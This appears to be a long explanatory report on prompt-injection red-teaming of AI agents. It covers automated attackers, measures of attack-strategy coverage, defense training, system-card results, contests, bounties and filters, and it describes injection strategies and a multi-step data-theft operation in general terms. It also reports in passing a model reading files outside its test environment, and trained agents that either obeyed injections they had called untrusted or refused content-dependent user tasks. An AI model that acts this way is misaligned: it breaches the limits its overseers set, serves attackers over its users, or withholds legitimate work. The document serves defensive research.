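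The researchers also chose the 40 tasks from pairs on which simple static attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) rightly treats the rates as a stress test, and they should not be read as the share of ordinary tasks on which an attack would work. The 40 tasks contain only 17 different attacker goals. All ten tasks from the Slack setting have the same goal, as do seven of the ten from the travel setting.

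A better test would need about 90 independent tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 47.5% and 27.5%. Detecting the difference between 15% and 20% on Llama would take about 900, and detecting the one-task gaps would take 3,000 or more. The test should also repeat the training several times, since reinforcement learning can turn out differently from run to run. He and colleagues calculate that running both searches on a larger set of 420 task pairs could take 209,160 agent runs for each defense tested.

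Even a solid difference would not show that a larger attack set weakens the defense. On Llama, PISmith's set was only 7% larger than RL-Hammer's, so those two comparisons provide almost no evidence about the effect of size. The largest set in the study, which came from the researchers' own attacker, gave the best defense. The safer conclusion is that the number of successful attacks poorly predicted how much the agent would learn from them.

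### Separating strategy from wording

He and colleagues suspect that both attackers kept reusing a few strategies. RL-Hammer had already satisfied its diversity rewards with superficial changes, and PISmith mostly stops rewarding unpredictable wording once its attacks succeed often enough. An attacker can then break many tasks with the same idea, which increases the number of successful attacks but teaches the defender very little.

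To test this, the researchers needed a way to compare the ideas behind injections instead of their wording. Ordinary measures of similarity mostly reflect email addresses, account numbers and other details of the task, so two injections that work the same way can look different.

Their method first has a language model read each successful injection and describe how it redirects the agent, without mentioning the particular task. One description might be that the injection claims the user's task is already finished. A second model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. An algorithm then looks for 32 basic strategies that can be combined to approximate all the descriptions:

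$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\Gamma \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert \Gamma \rVert_1$$

The columns of $X$ are the descriptions, the columns of $D$ are the 32 strategies, and $\Gamma$ records how much of each strategy goes into each description. The first term penalizes a poor approximation, and the second penalizes using many strategies at once, so that each description is a mix of only a few. A language model then names and defines each strategy in English.

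Given a new injection, the algorithm selects the known strategies that best match it, and another language model grades from 1 to 5 how completely those strategies explain the injection. The Explainability Score is this grade rescaled to between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that the known strategies already cover the idea.

The scale is strict, so a mean score of 0.2 does not mean that a collection contains a fifth of all strategies. Suppose an injection has two critical components, which count double, and one minor component. If the known strategies explain everything except the minor component, they cover 4/5 of the weight, and the score is 0.5. If they miss a critical component instead, they cover 3/5, and the score after a penalty is 0.

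### The plateau

He and colleagues sorted each attacker's successes by when it found them and built a new dictionary of strategies every 25 training steps from all the successes so far. They then scored how well each dictionary explained the unseen ChatInject attacks. If an attacker keeps finding relevant new strategies, the score should keep rising. RL-Hammer's score leveled off early, at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's stayed flat or gradually fell after the first two dictionaries.

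The downward drift is odd, because a collection that only grows cannot lose a strategy. The researchers suggest that repeated strategies dominated the calculation. The dictionary has only 32 places, so copies of a common strategy could displace a rare one that is still in the collection. The score therefore depends on how prominent a strategy is as well as whether it is present. That may be reasonable for training data, since an agent probably learns little from one example among thousands, but it is not quite what "coverage" suggests.

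The measure also depends on language models at nearly every step. A very small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, writes the descriptions and names the strategies, and one with 14 billion does the grading. He and colleagues acknowledge they have not checked the grader against human labels. They also scored the dictionaries only on ChatInject, so a collection rich in other strategies could still score badly.

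*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a separate study of attacks from public benchmarks, gives some support to the idea of describing attacks before comparing them. It grouped the attacks by their numerical representations. Pairs that used exactly the same techniques but came from different benchmarks landed in the same group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. The representations evidently reflected each benchmark's writing style more than the techniques the attacks shared, even though the researchers had told the model to represent how an attack worked.

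A language model had labeled the techniques in each attack. Damianakis also labeled a sample of 300 attacks by hand, and the two sets of labels agreed closely.

### Paying the attacker for new ideas

PIPETTE's own attacker also trains with reinforcement learning, but it earns an extra reward for coverage:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = s \times (1 - \text{ES})$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails, and ES is the Explainability Score. A working attack that the dictionary fully explains earns no extra reward, and neither does an unusual attack that fails. Every 25 steps, the software rebuilds the dictionary with the new strategies, so a new strategy earns extra reward only for a while. To encourage variety in GPT-Red's attacks, OpenAI instead trained it against many defenders.

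This attacker broke 70.54% of the training tasks on Qwen3-4B and supplied 8,299 attacks. Its dictionaries eventually explained the ChatInject attacks much better, with scores of about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. When He and colleagues repeated the four setups with its attacks, the worst success rates with reinforcement learning fell to 20.0% on Qwen3-4B and 10.0% on Llama. In the other two setups, they fell to 2.5% on Qwen3-4B and 5.0% on Llama.

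Those are the lowest rates in all four setups, which is more convincing than the comparison between RL-Hammer and PISmith. If the three collections were equally good and the setups were independent, a given collection would have a 1 in 81 chance of coming first in all four, but the setups share tasks and attacks. It is less clear that coverage made the difference. PIPETTE's attacker worked on 12 tasks per training step and the other two on four, so it saw more of the training tasks. The researchers mention the differences in sampling and dataset size, and do not claim that poor coverage fully explains the weaker defenses.

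The same group had tried an earlier version of the idea in June, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Training on standard templates plus RL-Hammer's attacks cut the average success rate of unseen static attacks to 19.6%, from 33.3% with no training. But the success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The generated attacks had clustered around two templates. Evidently an agent can still learn something from repetitive attacks, but it may end up no safer, or even less safe, against an attack based on an idea they lack.

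### Agents that stop working

An agent that does nothing is very hard to hijack, so defense training can look successful while making the agent useless. The table gives the share of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.86% | 40.21% |
| RL-Hammer's attacks, reinforcement learning | 54.64% | 29.90% |
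| RL-Hammer's attacks, supervised fine-tuning | 49.48% | 15.46% |
| PISmith's attacks, reinforcement learning | 60.82% | 25.77% |
| PISmith's attacks, supervised fine-tuning | 53.61% | 16.49% |
| PIPETTE's attacks, reinforcement learning | 59.79% | 35.05% |
| PIPETTE's attacks, supervised fine-tuning | 58.76% | 29.90% |
| PIPETTE's attacks and its full training method | 64.95% | 41.24% |

Supervised fine-tuning usually gave the lower attack success rates, but on Llama it also hurt task performance the most. After fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama finished 15 of the 97 tasks, down from 39, so it may have resisted some attacks only because it was less able to carry out the injected instructions. The main comparison on Qwen3-4B has the same problem, because the agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks resisted injections better than the one trained on PISmith's but finished six fewer ordinary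 tasks.

In their June paper, He and colleagues looked at how their trained agents failed. Some agents treated all outside content as unusable, even when the user's request depended on it, as when the user asked them to pay a bill. Others correctly described an instruction as untrusted and then followed it anyway.

A single reward at the end of a task is a coarse way to fix this, because it gives zero both to an agent that ignores the injection but gives up early and to one that sends the attacker money. PIPETTE's training method adds two things. First, the agent learns to check before each action whether the latest outside text contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether the planned action helps with something the user asked for. The agent may use facts from outside text to do the user's task, but it may not take on a new task because the text tells it to.

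Second, the method scores individual tokens of the agent's output. During training, the developer knows exactly where the injection is, so the software can ask how probable each token $y$ would have been under two opposite hints:

$$r(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid \text{hint to ignore the injection})}{P(y \mid \text{hint to follow it})}$$

If a token is four times as probable under the first hint as under the second, $r$ is about 1.4, and training encourages the token. If it is more probable under the second hint, training discourages it. The agent does not get these hints once it is in use.

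On Qwen3-4B, the outcome reward alone cut ChatInject's success rate from 46.19% to 3.57%. Adding the checks and token scores lowered it to 1.43%. They had a larger effect on usefulness, raising the share of users' tasks the agent finished under attack from 45.48% to 58.10%.

The full method scored 64.95% on clean tasks, compared with 61.86% before training. The difference is three tasks out of 97, so it is better read as no loss than as an improvement. Small differences on Llama mean even less, because in June the same researchers reported that the undefended model finished 48.5% of the clean tasks, eight more tasks than in November. Details of the test setup can therefore affect the results more than the defense does.

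### How well the finished defense held up

Static attacks almost never worked. Across five unseen kinds of attack on AgentDojo, the average success rate fell from 33.29% to 0.48% on Qwen3-4B and from 13.48% to 0.43% on Llama. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), the rates were 0.70% and 0.50%, respectively.

He and colleagues ran the adaptive searches on the same 40 weak spots, using Llama and two larger models, and these searches did better. "Earlier defense" means Meta-SecAlign for Llama and a method called SecOPD for Qwen3.6-27B.

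| Model | Search | No added defense | Earlier defense | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TAP | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genetic | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | TAP | 40.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Genetic | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | TAP | 50.0% | not tested | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Genetic | 92.5% | not tested | 10.0% |

GPT-OSS-20B's 92.5% is rather striking because OpenAI had already trained the model to follow the instruction hierarchy. The two larger models kept nearly all their ability on clean tasks, but under attack Qwen3.6-27B finished 87.5% to 90% of its users' tasks, down from 97.5%.

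These are good results against fairly weak attackers. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the injections, and the researchers gave it no instructions tailored to PIPETTE. In He and colleagues' own terms, the attacks were iterative-adaptive but not defense-adaptive. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr had found that TAP succeeded about four times as often against a small Qwen model when a stronger model wrote its attacks. The sample was also small, so an attack with a true success rate of 7% would still fail on all 40 tasks about one time in twenty.

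### A count of attacks is not a measure of coverage

Zorz concludes that when a vendor says it tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, customers can fairly ask how many of them were really the same attack.

PISmith's 7,132 attacks on Qwen3-4B came from 385 broken tasks, or about 19 per task. The total combines how many tasks the attacker could break, how many times it broke each one and how many ideas it used. A buyer who wants training data cares mostly about the number of ideas, which can't be determined from the total.

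Public datasets differ just as much. Damianakis and Psounis sorted attacks into six classes by how the text subverts the model, for instance by imitating a trusted source or giving a false reason to comply. They counted a class as covered if at least 5% of a dataset's templates used it. By that standard, the 2,000 templates they labeled from ASB cover two classes, AgentDojo's 36 templates cover four, and 20 templates from Greshake and colleagues' 2023 work cover all six.

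Coverage alone is not enough either, because those 20 templates are old and modern models probably resist many of them. Dataset builders could report how many attacks use each strategy, which models the attacks beat and how they were labeled. The most useful evidence would be whether an agent trained on the dataset resists attacks from other sources, which He and colleagues measured. In the June experiments, the genetic search succeeded against Qwen3-4B in 50.0% of cases after training on stock templates alone, and in 17.5% after training on the more varied machine-made attacks.

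### Do people cover more strategies?

PIPETTE compares only automated attackers, so a buyer cannot learn from it whether human attacks would have been better training data. People in Gray Swan's contest reused templates heavily, so human attacks may not be much more varied than those written by programs, which easily get stuck on one idea.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from LLMail-Inject, a contest where people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by several defenses. Damianakis and Psounis compared 4,000 templates from the contest with 4,663 from thirteen benchmarks. A template can belong to more than one class.

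| How the text works on the model | Benchmarks | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Gives or overrides instructions | 99% | 99% |
| Imitates a trusted source's format | 35% | 76% |
| Disguises the text | 5% | 69% |
| Gives a social reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Invents a role or situation | 14% | 4% |
| Dictates the form of the response | 8% | 12% |

The contestants clearly favored different approaches, and benchmarks with hardly any disguised text would have missed much of what they tried. But the contestants did not cover more classes. The contest passes the 5% mark in five of the six classes, as do two of the individual benchmarks, and the benchmarks combined pass it in all six.

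The table also doesn't compare people with machines. Researchers wrote many of the benchmark templates themselves. The contestants faced filters, so they had good reason to disguise their text, and an automated attacker facing the same filters might have done the same. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a related contest succeeded, so the sample mostly shows what people tried, much of which failed.

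Comparing the number of strategies across studies does not help much, because each group drew the boundaries between strategies differently. Schulhoff and colleagues listed 29 techniques, Toyer and colleagues found 16 strategies, and Dziemian and colleagues found 27. PIPETTE's dictionary has 32, but only because its designers fixed that number in advance after trying 16, 32 and 64. Dziemian and colleagues also kept repeated uses of one strategy by the same person in their data, because they could not decide how to remove them fairly.

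Other comparisons of people and programs measure success instead. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that users who automated their attacks on a set of security challenges succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Only 3% to 5% of users automated anything, and they may have been more skilled. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), which concerns red-teaming in general, reports a success rate of 75% with attacks that people devised and 78% with attacks that its own software proposed. Different parts of the paper put the rate for the two combined at 82% and 86%. The increase may mean that each source had something the other lacked, though a larger library might have helped regardless of who wrote it.

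A direct test would repeat He and colleagues' experiment with a collection of human-written attacks alongside the automated collections, using the same target and training, then testing on the same unseen attacks. The hard part would be deciding what makes the collections comparable. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attempt by a person costs far more than one by a program, so comparing equal numbers of attempts would favor people, while comparing equal budgets might favor programs. A buyer would probably care most about the comparison at equal budgets.

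## The end of 2026: How defenders use human findings and attack datasets

AI developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. The tests in the September 2026 cards use both stored human attacks and automated attackers. Results vary so much that the same model can look nearly immune in one test and easy to hijack in another.

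### What the system cards measure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for four kinds of test. None of the results below include Anthropic's filters against injections.

| Test | Who or what wrote the attacks | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Contestants | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 attempts |
| Web browser | Professional red-teamers | 2.64% | 10 of 110 within 10 attempts |
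| Computer use | Shade, an automated attacker | 0.07% | 2 of 14 within 200 attempts |
| Coding | A stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 38 of 40 within 200 attempts |

The first two tests use stored attacks, such as those red-teamers found while testing an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Gray Swan's Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test, though against earlier Claude models. Anthropic calls this setup deliberately permissive because real attackers don't know the scenario in advance and risk detection if they try 200 times.

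The 56.87% is also mostly a measurement of another model. Fable 5.1 has misuse classifiers, and the one for cybersecurity passes suspicious requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the coding test, and roughly 88% of the attacks in that group worked. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The classifiers may have removed the most dangerous requests, so this doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is immune. But a safeguard against one kind of misuse can send injections to a model that is less able to resist them.

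The choice of attacker can reverse a ranking of models. The older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. The newer version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. The setting matters too. VentureBeat found that results for Opus 4.8 differed by an order of magnitude across four settings.

OpenAI relies more on its own attacker model, GPT-Red. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded against Astra 0.21% of the time, and its direct injections 0.01%. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests because recent models had saturated them. It still tests for jailbreaks with a fixed set of attacks, but models such as GPT-Red wrote them. Half of these prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which let it check whether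 Astra had learned more than one attacker's habits. A stored attack dataset therefore no longer has to come from people, even for routine comparisons between models.

Other developers have published less. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared three companies and found that only one, evidently Anthropic, reported how success rates rose over as many as 200 attempts, or how they changed with safeguards on and off.

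### Contest attacks still find weaknesses

OpenAI also had Gray Swan test Astra on 1,810 stored attacks from its 2026 contests. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The figure for GPT-5.6 is surprising because in July the model had resisted every stored attack in OpenAI's copy of the late-2025 contest. The newer benchmark gives the attacker 15 tries, but this alone cannot explain the difference, since extra tries do not help if every attack fails. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan chose attacks for the benchmark that transferred well between models, which probably made it much harder. So a perfect score on one collection of human attacks did not predict the score on the next collection from the same organizer.

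The results also suggest that training against GPT-Red helps most against GPT-Red. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the success rate of GPT-Red's indirect injections fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or about eighteenfold. To compare this with the contest attacks, we can convert the 15-attempt figures into rates per attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, then

$$1 - (1-p)^{15} = 0.270 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 2.1\%, \qquad 1 - (1-p)^{15} = 0.085 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.6\%.$$

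That is only about a 3.5-fold improvement. The true averages are probably higher than 2.1% and 0.6%, because some scenarios are easier to break than others. The two tests also used different scenarios, but against Astra, stored human attacks still seem to have worked more often per attempt than GPT-Red's. So even a developer with a very strong automated attacker can learn from other sources of attacks.

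Scores on human attacks also depend on which attacks the tester includes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test setup, since Anthropic now also counts answers from the fallback model.

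Gray Swan's contests also make companies harder to compare. Anthropic points out that models contestants attacked directly usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, so it now leaves those models out. As partners in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, OpenAI and Anthropic can also train on some of the attacks, but neither company says alongside its score whether it trained the model on them.

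### Bounties and outside testers

Unlike contests, which collect attacks in bulk, bug bounties pay for rare ones. OpenAI invites independent researchers to find new injection techniques but pays only if they show a realistic path to exposing someone's data. OpenAI says it wants to learn of these problems quickly enough to fix them. A thousand rewordings of a known trick would earn nothing under these terms, though they could still be useful training data.

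Valuable findings can be rare. In Anthropic's public bounty, people had made about 100,000 attempts by June 5, 2026, and had found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks but no universal one, according to alphasignalai's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*. Those were jailbreaks, not injections, but a developer trying to fix a model would presumably pay much more for either of them than for the other attempts.

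Outside testers also catch mistakes in the tests. Gray Swan found that some runs labeled "without thinking" in its earlier evaluations of Claude 5 models had used step-by-step reasoning because a default setting had changed. Another outside partner noticed Fable 5.1 reading files outside its test environment. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught this and other recent incidents, and its own internal tests did not. None of these discoveries was an injection, and a larger attack dataset would not have led to them.

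However, outsiders are getting less access to models without safeguards. Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its misuse classifiers on. The results are closer to what customers experience but harder to interpret, as in the coding test, where an older model answered most of the requests.

### What a company without its own attacker can do

When a company builds an agent on someone else's model, the developer's system card doesn't cover the agent's own instructions, tools and data. A low attack success rate on Gray Swan's scenarios is weak evidence that a stranger can't get a particular travel agency's assistant to issue refunds.

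OpenAI can attack its own agents with advantages that such a company lacks. OpenAI lists full access to its models, detailed knowledge of its defenses and a lot of computing power. Customers benefit because the models they buy have trained against GPT-Red, but OpenAI uses it only internally, so they can't test their own products with it or run it to verify OpenAI's results.

RL-Hammer is different because its code is public. Anyone can use it to train an attacker against their own agent, and the number of trials need not be a financial obstacle. Suppose that training takes 100,000 trial injections, and each one uses 10,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the successor to Fable 5.1, the cost would be

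$$1{,}000 \times \$8 + 50 \times \$40 = \$10{,}000,$$

where 1,000 and 50 are the millions of input and output tokens. The bill would be several times higher for an agent that takes many steps per task, and the company would also need hardware and somebody who knows how to train models.

The bigger obstacle is that attacks on the best models succeed too rarely for the attacker to learn much, although practicing on an easier target, as RL-Hammer does, helps. The model's provider might also object to the traffic. OpenAI says its monitors can detect people who use its platform to research and test injections, and a legitimate tester may look a lot like a criminal. Criminals can also use the public code, though they face the same shortage of successes.

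Microsoft gives away a simpler tool, PyRIT, which includes stored prompts, automated methods such as PAIR and TAP, and models that score the results. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how PyRIT let Microsoft's red team move from fully manual testing to manual testing with automated help. Gray Swan sells Shade, software that attacks a customer's own agents, and Cygnal, a filter it trained on attacks that worked against recent models. The company advertises "attacks discovered by 23,000+ adversarial researchers", so the contest entries continue to earn money through these products, though most customers never see them.

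For a company like the travel agency, a public dataset is mainly useful as a quick first check. If old attacks from the dataset work, the product has a serious problem. If they fail, the company still needs to attack the parts it built, and its own staff may know better than any outside attacker which actions would be damaging.

### What real attackers do

All these tests are meant to imitate real attackers, but the companies publish much less about those attackers. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection on a significant scale. The injection sections of the two September system cards give no figures for real attacks, so readers can't tell from them whether this has changed or whether real injections look more like contest entries or GPT-Red's output.

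Evidence from related attacks suggests that criminals use simple methods when those are enough. In the experience of Microsoft's red team, basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely online than GCG's strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a study of 100 phishing pages that appeared to have fooled an automated detector. The attackers had used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. The red team's explanation is that most models were cheap to break, so attackers had no reason to spend more.

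That was in January 2025, and the explanation implies that attackers will change their methods as models improve. An attacker who copies an old injection from a forum has little chance against Fable 5.1. They could instead switch to a weaker model, pay for an automated search, or study one valuable target by hand.

Attacks may also be getting harder to recognize. Lang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* that early injections were direct commands, such as those placed in edited Wikipedia articles, while OpenAI now compares injections to the social engineering con artists use on employees. This sounds like Gray Swan's contest, where entrants most often gave the agent a plausible reason to act. But GPT-Red also posed as a trusted administrator to fool the vending machine, so the style of a real injection may not reveal whether a person or a program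 wrote it.

Records of real attacks are valuable because they are realistic by definition. When OpenAI sees an outside attacker use a new technique, it can feed the technique to its automated system, imitate the attack and adjust its defenses. A single incident can therefore lead to many training examples. But companies can only record the attacks they notice. An attack is less likely to be noticed if the agent still finishes the user's task and doesn't mention what else it did, so clumsy attacks are probably overrepresented in incident data.

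Public challenges provide some evidence about ordinary attackers. In June, Willison (2026) discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 public attempts to hijack it. Like GPT-5.6's perfect score on the contest attacks, this is weak evidence about skilled attackers, who differ from the typical participant in a public challenge. Willison thinks training has made these attacks much harder to carry out, but still recommends against deploying a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

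### Filters and limits on what an agent can do

Many companies put a filter between the agent and the outside world. After the defeats of 2025, the useful question is how much a filter slows an attacker down. Anthropic's injection filters, called probes, inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The stronger version of Shade is a demanding test of these probes in coding. All the models below used step-by-step reasoning.

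| Model | Attempts that succeeded, without probes | With probes | Scenarios broken, without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped about four-fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded on Opus 5, but an attacker with 200 tries still broke every scenario. They helped Sonnet 5 much less, possibly because it already resisted the obvious attacks that the probes would have caught. Anthropic does not say which attacks it used to build the probes, so the results don't separate known attacks from unfamiliar ones.

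The section also doesn't give the probes' false-alarm rate, which can determine whether a filter is usable. If an agent reads 10,000 outside texts a day and one contains an injection, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would raise about 100 false alarms for that one attack. Gray Swan advertises that Cygnal has the lowest false-alarm rate on the market, but buyers would do better to measure the rate on their own emails and documents. Attack datasets can't help with that, because measuring false alarms requires a good collection of harmless text, including some that contains instructions.

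Defenders can also assume that some injections will work, and try to limit the damage. Microsoft's red team advises developers to assume that a model given untrusted text can produce any output and may reveal any private information it has. In OpenAI's Atlas browser, users can run the agent without logging it in to any websites, so that an injection can't use their accounts. OpenAI also isolates the code its agents run, and makes the browser agent pause for approval before a purchase.

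These limits apply however an injection is worded, so testing them depends less on attack lists and more on varying the attacker's goal and the route to it. But an agent that can't log in can't answer email, and a user who has to approve every step may stop reading the approval requests. CaMeL and similar designs also restrict which tasks an agent can do.

Developers mix the two approaches. Claude's auto mode combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With auto mode on, none of the red-teamers' browser attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, compared with 29 without safeguards. That is a good result against stored attacks, but the second classifier is also a model that makes mistakes. A fixed rule against sending money to new accounts would protect the user even if an attacker fooled both classifiers.

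### Which work is left for people

Many in the field expect people to move from writing injections to choosing scenarios and goals, and checking results. Bullwinkel and colleagues make a detailed case for this. In one operation, they used injections in a less common language to find a product's internal functions. They then hid another injection in outside content to get the model to write a script that called those functions. Finally, they ran the script to steal private data. Each step depended on understanding the whole product. In another case, the weakness was an outdated video-processing program, which no list of injections would have revealed.

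They also argue that people have to judge results in fields such as medicine, where models were unreliable graders, and decide which new kinds of harm are worth testing for. Even when announcing GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues wrote that OpenAI would keep using human and third-party red-teaming.

But much of the Microsoft team's argument describes the models of early 2025. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Such a model could probably also examine an agent's tools and permissions and decide where to attack. Automated systems already create many of their own scenarios, as in GPT-Red's training, and OpenAI says its Atlas attacker found strategies that its human testers had missed.

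It is therefore plausible that automation will take over this work too, but the evidence is indirect. Finding flaws in software differs somewhat from noticing that an agent's ordinary behavior could harm someone, and the contests and the tests reported in system cards mostly give attackers scenarios that someone else chose. A fair test would give people and models the same unfamiliar product and compare the serious problems they found, including ones they weren't asked to look for.

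Checking is also becoming partly automatic. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many of the company's internal discussions and asked it whether a draft of the September system card's alignment section left out anything important. Anthropic calls this an experimental source of additional assurance, and its experts still read hundreds of transcripts themselves.
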